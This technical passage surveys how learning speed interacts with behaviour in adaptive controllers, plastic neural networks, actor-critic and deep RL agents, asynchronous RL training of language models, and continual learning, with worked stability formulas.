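A discrete-time model, again only an illustration, produces the whole cycle:

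x(t+1) = (a − θ(t))x(t) + d

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + μx(t)x(t+1)

The controller is meant to keep x at zero despite a small constant disturbance d. Let ψ = θ − a be the amount by which the gain θ exceeds its correct value a, and suppose μ = d = 0.1.

With ψ fixed, x settles at d/(1 + ψ), which is 0.1 at the starting value ψ = 0. Successive values of x have the same sign, so each update raises ψ, by about 0.001 at first. As ψ rises, x falls towards 0.05. To an observer, the controller would appear to improve for about 2,300 steps while it was approaching instability.

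When ψ passes 1, the frozen system loses stability, and any small noise makes x oscillate around its rest state with growing swings. Once the swings are large enough, successive values of x have opposite signs, so their product is negative and the updates lower the gain. Soon ψ drops below 1, the swings die away, and the drift resumes. If a little noise is always present, the bursts recur every few hundred steps.

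Both this controller and the one in the Rohrs example drift into instability, but only this one recovers. Here an alternating x is evidence that the gain is too high, and the rule correctly lowers it. The Rohrs rule responds to oscillation by strengthening the feedback, because it was designed for a plant in which that would be the right correction.

Varying the target prevents the bursts. If the target varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the rule uses the tracking error in place of x(t+1), the drift stops at about ψ = 0.09. Without this variation, the calm period lasts for a time proportional to 1/(μd²), so halving the disturbance d quadruples its length.

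In Espana and Praly's (1993) analysis, bursts occur not only after a steady drift but also while the parameters are almost fixed, in connection with self-sustained oscillations.

### Gains that never settle

In the 1980s several researchers studied adaptive controllers as nonlinear systems. *Bifurcations and chaos in a periodically forced prototype adaptive control system* cites papers from 1985 to 1988 by Rubio, Aracil and Camacho, by Salam and Bai, and by Mareels and Bitmead. *Nonlinear dynamics in adaptive control* (Mareels and Bitmead, 1986) uses a discrete-time example to show that the feedback gain can behave nonlinearly when the controller's model leaves out part of the plant.

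The following illustration has the same ingredient. The plant depends on its last two outputs, but the controller takes only the latest one into account:

x(t+1) = (a − θ(t))x(t) − bx(t−1)

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + μx(t+1)/x(t)

The constant b is positive. With μ = 1, the rule changes θ to the value that would have made x(t+1) zero if everything else had stayed the same. The parameter θ stops changing only if x(t+1) is zero, which the ignored term generally prevents.

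For any μ between 0 and 2, there is instead a stable pattern in which θ alternates between two values, one on either side of a. The size of x is multiplied at each step by

√(2b/(2 − μ))

so the output shrinks to zero if μ is below 2(1 − b) and grows without limit if μ is above it. When b = 0.6, the critical gain is 0.8. At μ = 1.2, the output grows by about 22% per step, although the plant would be stable with θ fixed at either of its two values. The instability comes from the alternation itself. As μ approaches zero, both values approach a, and the output shrinks as the frozen system predicts.

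### A controller with a critical adaptation gain

In one recent design, the learning equation becomes unstable while the controller's behaviour is settled. *Formalizing Neuromorphic Control Systems* (Medvedeva, Franci and Castaños, 2025) studies a controller that keeps a pendulum swinging with a chosen amplitude. The controller is "neuromorphic", meaning that it works with brief pulses, as neurons do. It pushes the pendulum each time the pendulum passes its lowest point. At the top of a swing, a sensor sends one bit indicating whether the swing was too large or too small, and this bit shortens or lengthens the next push.

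Let θ be the length of the push and θ* the length that gives the right amplitude. If the pendulum settles quickly, the learning equation is

θ(k+1) = qθ(k) − μ√q sgn(θ(k) − θ*)

where k counts the pushes, q is the fraction of θ that remains from one push to the next, and sgn is 1 or −1 according to the sign of its argument. The equation has a stable equilibrium as long as μ is below

θ*(1 − q)/√q

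In the worked case, θ* is 0.0915 and the critical gain is 0.0075. If the gain is lower than this, θ settles at too small a value because corrections do not fully make up for the decay, and if it is higher, θ oscillates around θ*.

Medvedeva and colleagues point out that the best gain is the critical one. This is exactly true if the controller's designer knows θ*, since the lasting error shrinks to zero as μ rises to the critical value. But just above that value, their bound on the error jumps to about 8% of θ*, so a designer who knows only a range for θ* has to accept some error.

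The reduced equation itself loses stability, so this is a bifurcation of learning. The outcome depends mainly on the balance between correction and decay, so halving both μ and the rate of decay keeps the controller on the same side of the critical value, though its swings become smaller. In simulations of the full pendulum, the reduced equation was reasonably accurate as long as μ was not too large.

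### Repairs and their costs

Anderson and Dehghani write in *Historical, generic and current challenges of adaptive control* that engineers now understand bursting and the Rohrs counterexample and have ways to mitigate them. Annaswamy and Fradkov distinguish two approaches, keeping the input persistently exciting and changing the learning rule.

Persistent excitation disturbs the plant that the controller is supposed to keep steady. Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960 under the name "dual control". The controller has to probe the plant to learn about it while being cautious enough to keep it stable.

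**Projection** keeps θ within fixed limits. Hussain and colleagues prove that this keeps the tracking error bounded for any bounded reference, provided that the real plant, including its extra lag, is stable with θ at its lower limit. The designer must therefore know something about the plant in advance. For the Rohrs plant, if the designer knows only that a_p is between −1 and 1, the proof allows limits of ±L for any L between about 4 and 26.

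The proof relies on learning being fast enough. A large error pushes θ to its lower limit, where the plant is stable and the error shrinks again. If μ is smaller, θ takes longer to get there and the error has more time to grow, so the guaranteed bound is looser. Projection keeps the error bounded but does not guarantee that it goes to zero.

**A dead zone** stops learning whenever the error is small. In the bursting model, a dead zone slightly wider than 0.1 would prevent the drift, because x starts at 0.1. However, the controller would never correct real errors that fall inside the dead zone. The designer also needs to know how large the disturbance can be, since one larger than the dead zone allows for would restart the drift.

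**Leakage** adds a term that pulls θ back towards a preset value, usually zero. In the bursting model, the rule becomes

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + μ(x(t)x(t+1) − σθ(t))

where σ is the strength of the leak. At any equilibrium x² = σθ, so an error remains even when there is no disturbance. Suppose a = 2, which means that the plant is unstable unless θ is above 1. With σ = 0.01, the output then cannot rest closer to zero than 0.1.

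### Neurons and synapses that change together

The network that Clark and Abbott studied has no task and no target. Its N neurons interact through fixed random connections J and plastic connections θ:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j (J_ij + θ_ij) tanh(x_j)

p dθ_ij/dt = −θ_ij + (k/N) tanh(x_i) tanh(x_j)

The parameter g sets the strength of the random connections, whose variance is g²/N. The parameter k sets the strength of plasticity, which is Hebbian when k is positive and anti-Hebbian when k is negative. The parameter p is the ratio of the synapses' time constant to the neurons', so it corresponds to 1/ε.

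Each plastic change is of order 1/N, much smaller than a random connection, which is of order 1/√N. But the plastic changes follow a common pattern, so their effects add up to an input as large as the one from the random connections. An experimenter who measured single synapses could easily miss these changes.

At p = 2.5 the network behaves as follows.

| g | k | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Zero, or positive but weak | Dies out |
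| Below 1 | Positive and strong | Either dies out or is chaotic, depending on the starting state |
| Above 1 | Zero | Chaotic |
| Above 1 | Positive | Chaotic and slower |
| Above 1 | Negative | Chaotic and faster, with an oscillating component |
| Either | Positive and very strong | Chaotic at first, then settles at one of very many stable rest states |

The last row describes networks of finite size. The number of stable rest states grows exponentially with N. It does not depend on p, which fits the determinant argument, because changing the speed of learning does not create or remove equilibria.

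### Why strong plasticity slows the neurons

The plastic connections store a fading record of recent activity. Solving the second equation and substituting the result into the first shows that plasticity gives each neuron an extra input, which is a sum of its own past activity weighted by how recent each moment is and by how closely the whole network's activity at that moment resembled the network's current activity. A positive k pulls the network back towards its recent states, and a negative k pushes it away from them. This push acts as delayed negative feedback, which produces the oscillation.

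When k is small and neurons change much faster than synapses, successive states have little in common, so their effects on the synapses mostly cancel and averaging works well. As k rises, the pull slows the neurons, and successive states become more alike. Their combined effect on the synapses is then larger, which slows the neurons further. If τ is the time over which activity changes substantially, this feedback becomes strong when kτ/p is comparable with g, and τ then rises steeply.

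A small ε does not guarantee that averaging works in this network. Clark and Abbott found that when p and k are both large, a finite network can have two kinds of activity at the same parameter values. In one, the neurons are fast and the effect of plasticity averages out. In the other, the synapses slow the neurons down. Timescale separation then depends on the network's state as well as on p.

To find which variables drive the motion, they calculated the eigenvalues of the full system. With strong Hebbian plasticity, these split into a fast band of decaying disturbances, mainly in neural activity, and a slow band, mainly of synaptic change, that includes every growing disturbance. By their measure, synapses account for k²/(k² + 1) of a disturbance on the border between growth and decay, or 80% at k = 2. They suggest viewing such a network as synapses connected by neurons.

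### How plasticity creates chaos in a silent network

When g is below 1, a network without plasticity always falls silent. Strong Hebbian plasticity can keep a network active, but only if it is already active enough. Weak activity still dies out because, at low levels, the extra input from plasticity is proportional to the cube of the activity, while the decay is proportional to the activity itself.

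This is easiest to see without random connections, when g = 0. Every neuron then rests at 0 or at ±x, where x is a positive solution of x = k tanh³(x). For small x, the right-hand side is close to kx³, which is much smaller than x, so no rest state exists just above zero. The first non-zero solution appears at x = 1.42, when k reaches 2.02. This active state is steady when g = 0, but random connections can make it chaotic when g is between 0 and 1.

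The silent state remains stable throughout, so simulations from random starting states usually do not reach the chaotic state. Clark and Abbott reached it by starting with a chaotic network at g above 1 and lowering g. In a finite network, this chaos eventually collapses, but its typical lifetime grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Freezable chaos

Clark and Abbott use the name freezable chaos for activity that is chaotic while the synapses change but settles whenever an experimenter halts them. In their example with g = 2.25 and p = 2.5, the effect of halting the synapses depends on k:

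- At k = 0.6, the neurons stay chaotic and keep no trace of their state at the moment of halting.
- At k = 1.2, the neurons stay chaotic but fluctuate around that state.
- At k = 1.55, the neurons settle at a stable rest state close to it.

Only the last case is freezable chaos. In tests of the rest state's stability, the neurons returned to the stored pattern after being disturbed and again after later being held near zero. Chaos resumed when the synapses were allowed to change again.

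The frozen network is stable because its plastic connections pull the neurons towards a recent pattern of activity. This moves many of them to the flat ends of the tanh curve, where they respond weakly to one another. Disturbances spread through the random connections with an effective strength of g times the root-mean-square slope of the curve, and they die away if this strength is below 1.

While the network runs, its synapses continuously record its activity. At every moment the neurons have a stable rest state to approach, but the random connections keep their activity changing. This new activity overwrites the old record, which moves the rest state before the neurons reach it. When the synapses stop changing, the rest state stays fixed. The neurons continue some way in the direction they were going before they settle, so the stored pattern is closest to a state the network would have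 reached shortly afterwards if the synapses had kept changing.

The stored pattern also depends on the match between the plastic connections and the random connections J. When the researchers halted the synapses and then shuffled J, the rest state disappeared and the neurons' activity became chaotic. After they let the synapses adapt to the new J, halting them produced a stable rest state again.

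Clark and Abbott propose freezable chaos as a mechanism for working memory, in which a network stores its current state by switching plasticity off. The current model can hold only one item at a time, whereas people can hold about seven.

### Later theory on the onset of chaos

Du and Huang (2025), in *Synaptic plasticity alters the nature of chaos transition in neural networks*, studied how plasticity changes the onset of chaos as g increases. They assumed that the plastic connections adjust instantly to activity, the opposite extreme from slow learning. Without plasticity, chaos begins at g = 1 and grows gradually from zero, but they found that with k above about 0.8, it begins below g = 1 and is strong from the start.

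Clark and Abbott's theory gives a similar result for synapses that take time to change. Near g = 1, the neurons' mean squared output is (g − 1)/(1 − k). This formula describes a gradual onset but makes sense only for k below 1. Sudden onset with strong Hebbian plasticity therefore does not seem to depend on a particular learning speed.

This depends on the learning rule. Du and Huang found that anti-Hebbian plasticity leaves the onset gradual and at g = 1. The same is true of a rule based on feedback from the network's output and of a homeostatic rule, which steers neurons' activity towards a target.

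Their method looks for rest states without checking whether they are stable, so it cannot establish that a network is chaotic. They therefore simulated networks of 1,000 neurons and measured how fast nearby trajectories separate. The results roughly matched the theory in part of the range. Elsewhere, trajectories converged even though the theory predicted chaos, because the network could also settle into one of many stable rest states.

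## Online reinforcement learning, where the policy chooses its own training data

Online reinforcement learning is a closed loop because the agent's policy determines which situations it learns from. As the policy changes, learning can rely on outdated value estimates, data from older behaviour, or episodes that began under older parameters.

### Why the classical proofs make the critic faster

When an actor–critic agent changes its policy (the actor), its old value estimates (the critic) become wrong. While they are wrong, they can push the policy in the wrong direction.

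Konda and Borkar broke this circle by giving the critic larger steps than the actor. Their analysis covered agents that store a separate value for every state, and Konda and Tsitsiklis extended it to critics that compute values as weighted sums of features. Here ε is the actor's step size divided by the critic's, and it shrinks to zero as in Borkar's general theory. The actor can then treat the critic's estimates as correct.

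Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, point out that updating the actor more slowly than the critic imitates policy iteration, an older method that evaluates a fixed policy, improves it, and evaluates it again. For example, a commuter with two routes to work might drive in her usual way for weeks, until she knows how long it takes, and only then change how often she uses each route. A slow actor also keeps the critic's task simple, because the equation for the values is linear when the policy is fixed.

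### What the single-timescale proofs show

Practitioners often update the actor and the critic at similar speeds, and proofs that cover this practice came later. Olshevsky and Gharesifard (2022), in *A Small-Gain Analysis of Single Timescale Actor Critic*, analyse an agent that makes one critic update for every actor update, with step sizes in a fixed ratio. Because ε never shrinks, they cannot assume that the critic is nearly right at any given step.

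Olshevsky and Gharesifard treat the agent as a feedback loop. An error in the critic causes a limited error in the actor's next update, and each actor update causes a limited error in the critic. Each limit is a gain, the ratio of the effect to its cause. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, errors shrink each time they go round the loop. This result is the small-gain theorem from control theory, and Olshevsky and Gharesifard use a nonlinear version of it.

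Slowing the actor can increase the number of samples the agent needs. Suppose that the actor's step size in a run of T steps is T^(−u). The bound on the squared gradient is then the larger of T^(−u), which comes from the noise that large steps add, and T^(−(1−u)), which comes from the slow progress of small steps. The bound is smallest at u = 1/2, where it is T^(−0.5). Slowing the actor to u = 0.6, so that the critic can keep up, worsens it to T^(−0.4). Ignoring constants, the agent would then need about 100,000 samples instead of 10,000 to bring the bound down to 0.01.

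A small gradient shows only that the policy has nearly stopped improving, which could happen at a poor policy. In *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) prove the stronger result that expected return approaches the best possible return, though for a simpler agent that stores separate numbers for every state and action. Their proof tracks the sum of the actor's error and the square of the critic's error, because this sum falls steadily while neither error does so alone.

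Both papers write ε for the accuracy they want to reach. The table calls it δ, because ε here is the timescale ratio.

| Analysis | Step sizes at step k | Guarantee | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier two-timescale proofs | Actor's falls faster than critic's | Squared gradient at most δ | About δ^(−2.5) |
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | Both fall as k^(−1/2) | Squared gradient at most δ | About δ^(−2) |
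| Kumar and colleagues | Both fall as k^(−2/3) | Return within δ of the best | About δ^(−3) |

The last row is an improvement even though its exponent is larger, because the earlier single-timescale results imply only δ^(−4) for the return. Halving the remaining error now takes 8 times as many samples rather than 16.

Separation between actor and critic is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary. These rates are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a slower actor always learns more slowly in practice. They also do not show that any fixed ratio is safe in every system. The game that Fiez and Ratliff studied became unstable above ε = 1/2, whereas Prytula's small recommender model still converged at ε = 2.

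The single-timescale proofs also keep a separation between acting and learning. Olshevsky and Gharesifard let the critic lag behind the policy, but they assume that each of the critic's samples comes from the current policy's long-run distribution. To obtain such a sample, an agent can hold its policy fixed, act until the environment has mixed, and discard all but the last observation. They also assume that one mixing rate holds for every policy the agent might try.

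Kumar and colleagues make a similar assumption about sampling. Their procedure multiplies the average work needed to collect a sample by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Here γ is the discount factor, the number by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. They list one single-timescale proof, by Chen and Zhao, that uses consecutive observations instead. Its step sizes still fall towards zero, so learning eventually becomes slow compared with any fixed mixing time.

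### Reversing the order

If the actor takes the larger steps instead, the policy settles on the action that looks best under the current estimates, and the critic slowly revises its values as if the agent will take that action. Bhatnagar and colleagues call this critic–actor and show that it imitates value iteration, another classical method, which updates the values without first evaluating a complete policy.

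Critic–actor provably comes as close as desired to the optimal policy if the limit on the size of the policy parameters is large enough. In experiments on problems with 400 to 10,000 states, it matched ordinary actor–critic in accuracy and computing effort. So the timescales can be far apart whether the actor or the critic learns faster.

A commuter who followed this method would switch immediately to whichever route looked quicker and revise her estimates slowly. She might then never drive the other route again, and so never find out that it had improved. The proof rules this out by requiring the agent to keep updating every state and every action in at least a fixed share of steps. Bhatnagar and colleagues also allow the agent to draw what it updates from distributions chosen in advance. We can therefore conclude little from this result about an agent that stops collecting data on the alternatives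 because its policy changed too soon.

### Policy churn

In 2022, Schaul and colleagues gave the name policy churn to the change in a game-playing agent's preferred actions after a single update. They measured it by comparing the agent's network with a copy one update older, on states from the agent's stored experience. Across 15 Atari games, each update changed the preferred action in an average of about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, two agents with very different networks and training methods.

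A DQN-like agent makes about 10 million updates in a full training run. At these rates, its preferred action in a typical state changes about a million times. By comparison, a network that learns to recognise handwritten digits changes its label for a typical image about ten times.

To test whether the closed loop causes churn, Schaul and colleagues trained agents normally for 50 million frames and then continued training on games played by a fixed copy of the policy. Churn stayed high. It also stayed high when they replaced the agent's changing estimates of future reward with the rewards that actually followed. It dropped sharply only when they stopped the deeper layers from learning, so that the agent fitted a linear function.

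"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" concludes that deep learning with noisy updates is the most likely cause of rapid changes in the policy's preferred actions. DoubleDQN corrects its value estimates for 32 stored moves at a time, but the network uses the same weights for every state, so each correction also shifts the estimates for other states. When the top two actions in a state have nearly equal estimated values, a small shift can change which one the policy prefers.

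Churn has a strong effect on behaviour, however, because it makes the agent try different actions. These agents normally take a random action about 1% of the time here, to discover alternatives. In many games, DoubleDQN learned well without any random actions after the start of training. Schaul and colleagues then let an old copy of the network choose the actions and refreshed it only every 120,000 frames, or 7,500 updates. Performance fell in some games. With neither churn nor random actions, it collapsed in most of them.

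A slower policy is therefore not always better. If the policy stays the same while behaviour settles, the agent collects accurate data about a narrow set of situations. But refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so these agents did not need most of the churn to explore.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, describe how churn can build up in an agent that learns both values and a policy:

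1. An update to the value network changes its estimates for states outside the batch of data.
2. The changed estimates alter which actions look best there, and so alter the next change to the policy.
3. The policy update, in turn, changes actions in states outside its own batch.
4. Those actions enter the targets for the next value update, and the errors go round again.

This chain can bypass a safeguard in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy, but it enforces the limit only on the states in the current batch, so the policy can move further in other states without triggering it.

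Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states and penalises any change in the network's outputs on them since the previous update. In effect, this slows changes to the policy and value estimates on states that the agent is not trying to correct, while leaving the intended corrections at full speed. In Tang and Berseth's tests on 20 online tasks and 8 fixed datasets, CHAIN improved results in most cases but lowered a few scores on the fixed datasets.

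CHAIN produced large gains in big networks, raising PPO's average score in a simulated four-legged walking task from about 3,000 to 4,900 when the networks were four times their usual width. In ordinary online actor–critic agents, reducing churn in the policy often helped, but reducing it in the value estimates helped only slightly.

These results may be compatible with the finding that churn aids exploration, because the two interventions differ. Schaul and colleagues held the acting policy fixed for thousands of updates, whereas CHAIN lets it change and only reduces the side effects of each update. Schaul and colleagues also found that a method that widens the gaps between action values reduced churn, and that the agent could still learn without random actions. An agent may need some variation in its policy but be harmed by the amount that deep networks produce by default.

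### Target networks as a deliberate slowing

DQN agents already contain a part that their designers slowed on purpose. To learn the value of an action, the agent moves its estimate towards a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next state, and Q is the estimated value of an action a′ there. The maximum is over all actions a′. The parameters θ⁻ belong to the target network, an older copy of the agent's own network. If the agent used its current parameters θ instead, every update would move the target along with the estimate. With θ⁻ held fixed for thousands of updates, the agent fits a target that stands still, and θ can settle before the next copy replaces θ⁻.

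For example, suppose that state A always leads to state B, where the episode ends, and that no reward ever arrives. The agent estimates the value of A as θ and that of B as 2θ, so the correct θ is 0. If the agent trains only on the step from A to B, with γ = 0.9, its target is 0.9 × 2θ⁻ = 1.8θ⁻, where θ⁻ is the fixed copy of θ. While θ⁻ is fixed, θ converges to 1.8θ⁻. But each new copy is 1.8 times further from zero than the last, so the estimates grow without limit. Refreshing the copy less often delays this growth but does not prevent it.

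If the agent trains equally often on B, where the episode ends and the target is 0, the best fit to both targets is θ = 0.36θ⁻, and the error shrinks with every copy. The slow target makes each round of fitting stable, but the data determine whether successive rounds converge. An agent that always trained on its own complete episodes would see B as often as A, but one that trained on a skewed selection of stored moves might not.

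A slow target can also increase the number of samples needed. Olshevsky and Gharesifard cite an analysis of an actor–critic method with a target update, which runs on three timescales and needs about δ^(−3) samples, compared with δ^(−2) for their own. But Tang and Berseth suggest that the delayed copy already reduces churn in the value estimates, which might explain why CHAIN added so little there.

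### Replacing the weights in the middle of a response

In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is often a single response, such as a solution to a mathematics problem. The model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A program then checks the answer and assigns a reward, and the trainer updates the weights. Some responses run to tens of thousands of tokens, so if the trainer waits for the slowest one, most of the hardware sits idle.

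*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generation took about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step when the trainer waited in this way. In the paper's own tests, which used shorter responses, generation took 49% to 58%.

To save time, engineers usually generate a large set of responses and make several updates from it. By the last update, the policy differs from the one that generated the data. The number of updates separating the two is called the policy lag. In a round of G updates, it rises from 0 to G − 1, then returns to 0 when the next round begins.

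*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) generates responses and trains the model at the same time. After every update, the machines that generate the responses pause briefly to load the new weights, then continue the unfinished responses. The early tokens of a long response therefore come from older weights than the later ones. The model also keeps the intermediate results it computed for earlier tokens with the old weights. The activity x therefore depends on several values of θ, and no single frozen system describes the episode.

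PipelineRL was used to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 17,000 mathematics problems, using 128 graphics processors (GPUs), and was compared with conventional training in rounds of different lengths. It reached the same reward about twice as fast as rounds of 32 updates. The comparison is not entirely direct, because the conventional method was simulated in the PipelineRL system and its speed on the full set of processors was estimated.

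Per response processed, PipelineRL learned as well as training in rounds of 8 or 16 updates. Training in rounds of 32 was slower and became unstable, and rounds of 64 diverged. Yet some tokens in PipelineRL were more than 50,000 responses old, which is about 49 updates at a batch size of 1,024. So the largest lag in the data alone does not determine whether training is stable.

The trainer corrects for lag by multiplying the contribution of each old choice by an importance weight, which is the choice's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that made it. If the old policy chose a token with probability 0.1 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.3, the weight is 3. Very large weights make the updates noisy, so Piché and colleagues cap the weights at 5.

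The spread of the weights, measured by the effective sample size, also shows how stale the data are. The effective sample size is 1 if all the weights are equal, and 0.5 if half are zero and the rest are equal. By this measure, PipelineRL's data were about as fresh as those from rounds of 8 updates, even though PipelineRL's data had a greater maximum lag. For rounds of 16 and especially 32, the effective sample size fell during training.

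In a separate test, Piché and colleagues generated each response with a sequence of saved weights and compared the distribution of these mixed responses with that of the newest weights alone. The mixed responses stayed close to the newest weights' distribution, whereas responses generated entirely by old weights drifted further from it as the lag grew. Recomputing the stored intermediate results after each change of weights helped only slightly.

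In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) later used the same technique to train a larger model, with 106 billion parameters, at the company Prime Intellect. They allow several policies to write one response, but discard it if more than eight have worked on it. With responses of up to 65,536 tokens, a training step took about 25 minutes, and more than twice as long when the policy was not updated during generation. A response written by eight policies could therefore have been in progress for more than three hours.

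They also ignore any token whose importance weight falls outside the range from 0.5 to 5. Some of this mismatch has nothing to do with lag, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to a token even with identical model weights. They report that this difference can crash a run after several days.

In an early test of how well training algorithms cope with old data, rewards collapsed under GSPO, one of the two algorithms tested. This suggests that the tolerable lag depends on the algorithm, although the test did not rule out other causes of the collapse.

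*Motif 3* (Motif Technologies, 2026) sets a much stricter limit. It discards data more than one update old, and the trainer waits if it has no eligible batch. It also limits importance weights to between 0.2 and 5. The method gives up some speed to keep the data close to the current policy.

Neither safeguard fully removes the effects of lag. A weight for a single token corrects for the choice of that token but not for the text before it, which the current policy might never have produced. Discarding old responses also removes slow ones more often than quick ones, which could tilt training towards shorter answers. It is also easier to show that a method speeds up generation than that it improves learning. Of the 80 methods that Gholipour and colleagues compare, only 12 have reported evidence of both more efficient generation of a given set of responses and a reduction in how much generation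 the model needs to learn.

### How delay limits the speed of learning

A model with one variable, again only an illustration, shows why old data call for slower learning. Let θ be the distance of a policy parameter from its best value, and suppose that each correction uses data generated a time τ earlier:

dθ/dt = −ε θ(t − τ)

Without the delay, θ would shrink to zero for every positive ε, but the delay makes corrections arrive late, which can cause oscillations, as it did in model C.

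To find the limit, try a solution of the form e^(λt), which requires λ = −ε e^(−λτ). The system is on the border between stability and instability when λ is purely imaginary, so set λ = iω. The real part of the equation gives cos(ωτ) = 0 and the imaginary part gives ω = ε sin(ωτ). The first solution is ωτ = π/2 with ω = ε, so θ settles only if

ετ < π/2 ≈ 1.57

The product ετ measures how much learning happens during one delay, so it plays the role that ε alone plays in models where behaviour settles in about one unit of time.

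| ετ | What happens to small errors |
|---|---|
| Below 0.37 (1/e) | Die away without oscillating |
| 1 | Oscillate, shrinking to about 22% of their size each cycle |
| 1.57 (π/2) | Oscillate at constant size, with a period of 4τ |
| 2 | Oscillate, growing by about 90% each cycle |

If the agent can learn from an episode only after finishing it, τ is at least as long as the episode. Making episodes ten times as long then requires learning to be ten times as slow.

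The same limit applies to separate updates. If each update subtracts a fraction α of the policy's error from k updates earlier, the error shrinks to zero only when α is less than 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)). This limit is 1 for a lag of one update, 0.18 for a lag of 8, and 0.048 for a lag of 32.

If all G updates in a conventional round respond to the error θ₀ at its start, the round ends with an error of (1 − αG)θ₀. Training is therefore stable only if αG is less than 2, so doubling the length of the round halves the largest stable α. Piché and colleagues saw a change in this direction when they lengthened the rounds from 16 updates to 32 and then 64 at the same learning rate.

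The model also suggests why PipelineRL could tolerate a larger maximum lag. In a long response, the lag falls from its maximum at the first token to almost nothing at the last. If the data have lags spread evenly between 0 and τ, learning is stable if ετ < π²/2, or about 4.9. The agent can learn about three times as fast as one whose data all have lag τ, because recent data begin to reverse a correction before it overshoots.

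Real training uses importance weights and age limits to reduce the influence of old data, which should make it more stable than the formula predicts. But old data also make the weights uneven, so a few responses dominate each update and the updates become noisier. A run could then fail without oscillating first. Senghaas and colleagues reported a collapse in reward, not regular swings with a period of about four lags.

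α is also hard to infer from a learning rate. The optimisers in these runs, Adam and Muon, rescale every update, so step size is not proportional to the remaining error. And the policy has billions of parameters, some of which may be close to their limit while others are far from it.

Finally, the lag is not a fixed number. Piché and colleagues estimate the maximum lag in updates as

(responses in progress ÷ batch size) × (longest response ÷ average response)

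If every response becomes twice as long, this lag stays the same, because the trainer waits twice as long for each batch and learning slows too. The lag grows if the longest responses lengthen more than the average one. Responses usually become much longer during this kind of training, so a run that starts within its limit could exceed it without anyone changing the settings.

In one worked example, 44 GPUs each generate 192 responses at a time, the batch size is 128, and the longest response is twice the average length. The maximum lag is then about 130 updates. With a batch size of 2,048 and the same number of responses in progress, it would be about 8.

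## Continual learning, where training never ends

In the classical two-timescale proofs, the learning rate falls to zero. A continual learner cannot allow this, because its data or tasks keep changing. These changes add a third timescale, so learning must be slow compared with behaviour but fast compared with changes in the world.

### The best speed for following a moving target

In this illustration, the best value r of a parameter rises at speed v. Learning moves θ towards r, while regular swings in behaviour disturb the corrections by up to c:

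dr/dt = v

dθ/dt = ε(r − θ + c cos t)

Without the swings, θ ends up rising at the same speed as r. This requires ε(r − θ) = v, so θ lags by v/ε. The swings add a ripple of about cε, because a faster learner moves further before each swing reverses. The largest error is therefore about

v/ε + cε

The first term falls as ε rises and the second grows. Setting the derivative, −v/ε² + c, to zero gives the best rate, ε = √(v/c). The two terms are then equal and add up to 2√(vc), and no other constant rate does better. With v = 0.0001 and c = 1:

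| ε | Lag | Ripple | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

At the best rate, behaviour takes about 1 unit of time, learning takes about 100, and the world takes 10,000 to move by 1. Learning is a hundred times slower than behaviour and a hundred times faster than the world. If the world sped up to v = 0.25, the best ε would be 0.5, and neither separation would hold.

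The trade-off depends on the kind of disturbance. Random noise adds an error proportional to √ε instead of ε, so the best learning rate is proportional to v^(2/3) and the smallest error to v^(1/3). If the world changed 100 times more slowly, the smallest error would fall by a factor of 10 with regular swings but only about 4.6 with random noise.

### Loss of plasticity

The tracking model assumes that a learner keeps learning at the same speed, but long training can make a neural network worse at learning new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Loss of plasticity differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before, and can occur even when the network remembers its old tasks perfectly.

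In the slow–fast equations, learning proceeds at rate ε g(x, θ). Even if the engineer keeps ε fixed, g may respond less and less to errors, which lowers the effective learning speed. In the table above, reducing that speed from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the error five times as large.

In the best-known demonstration, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of image apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy fell from as much as 88% on early tasks to about the level of a simple linear network, or below it, by the 2,000th task. This happened at every learning rate they tried.

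In another test, a network learned 100 classes of image, with five added at a time. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

They also used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot. On a floor with constant friction, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Although the environment's rules stayed the same, the robot's behaviour kept changing the data it learned from.

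These networks were small by current standards. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, over and over. After every cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured its average error during that training.

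The two smallest models became worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh. Larger models got worse later still, but the delay grew less than proportionally with model size. The researchers also found plasticity loss when they trained on a fixed mixture of languages.

The average error reflects both how well a model does at the start of the Vietnamese training and how fast it improves, so it is not a pure measure of learning speed. Over 48 cycles, training draws 240 billion tokens per language from a pool of 100 billion, so repeated data could explain part of the later decline.

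Resetting a network's weights restores its learning speed but discards what it has learned. *FIRE* (2026) reports that plasticity loss in language models worsened with longer pretraining, but that a full reset still performed poorly because the lost knowledge mattered more than the restored plasticity.

### Gradual and sudden change

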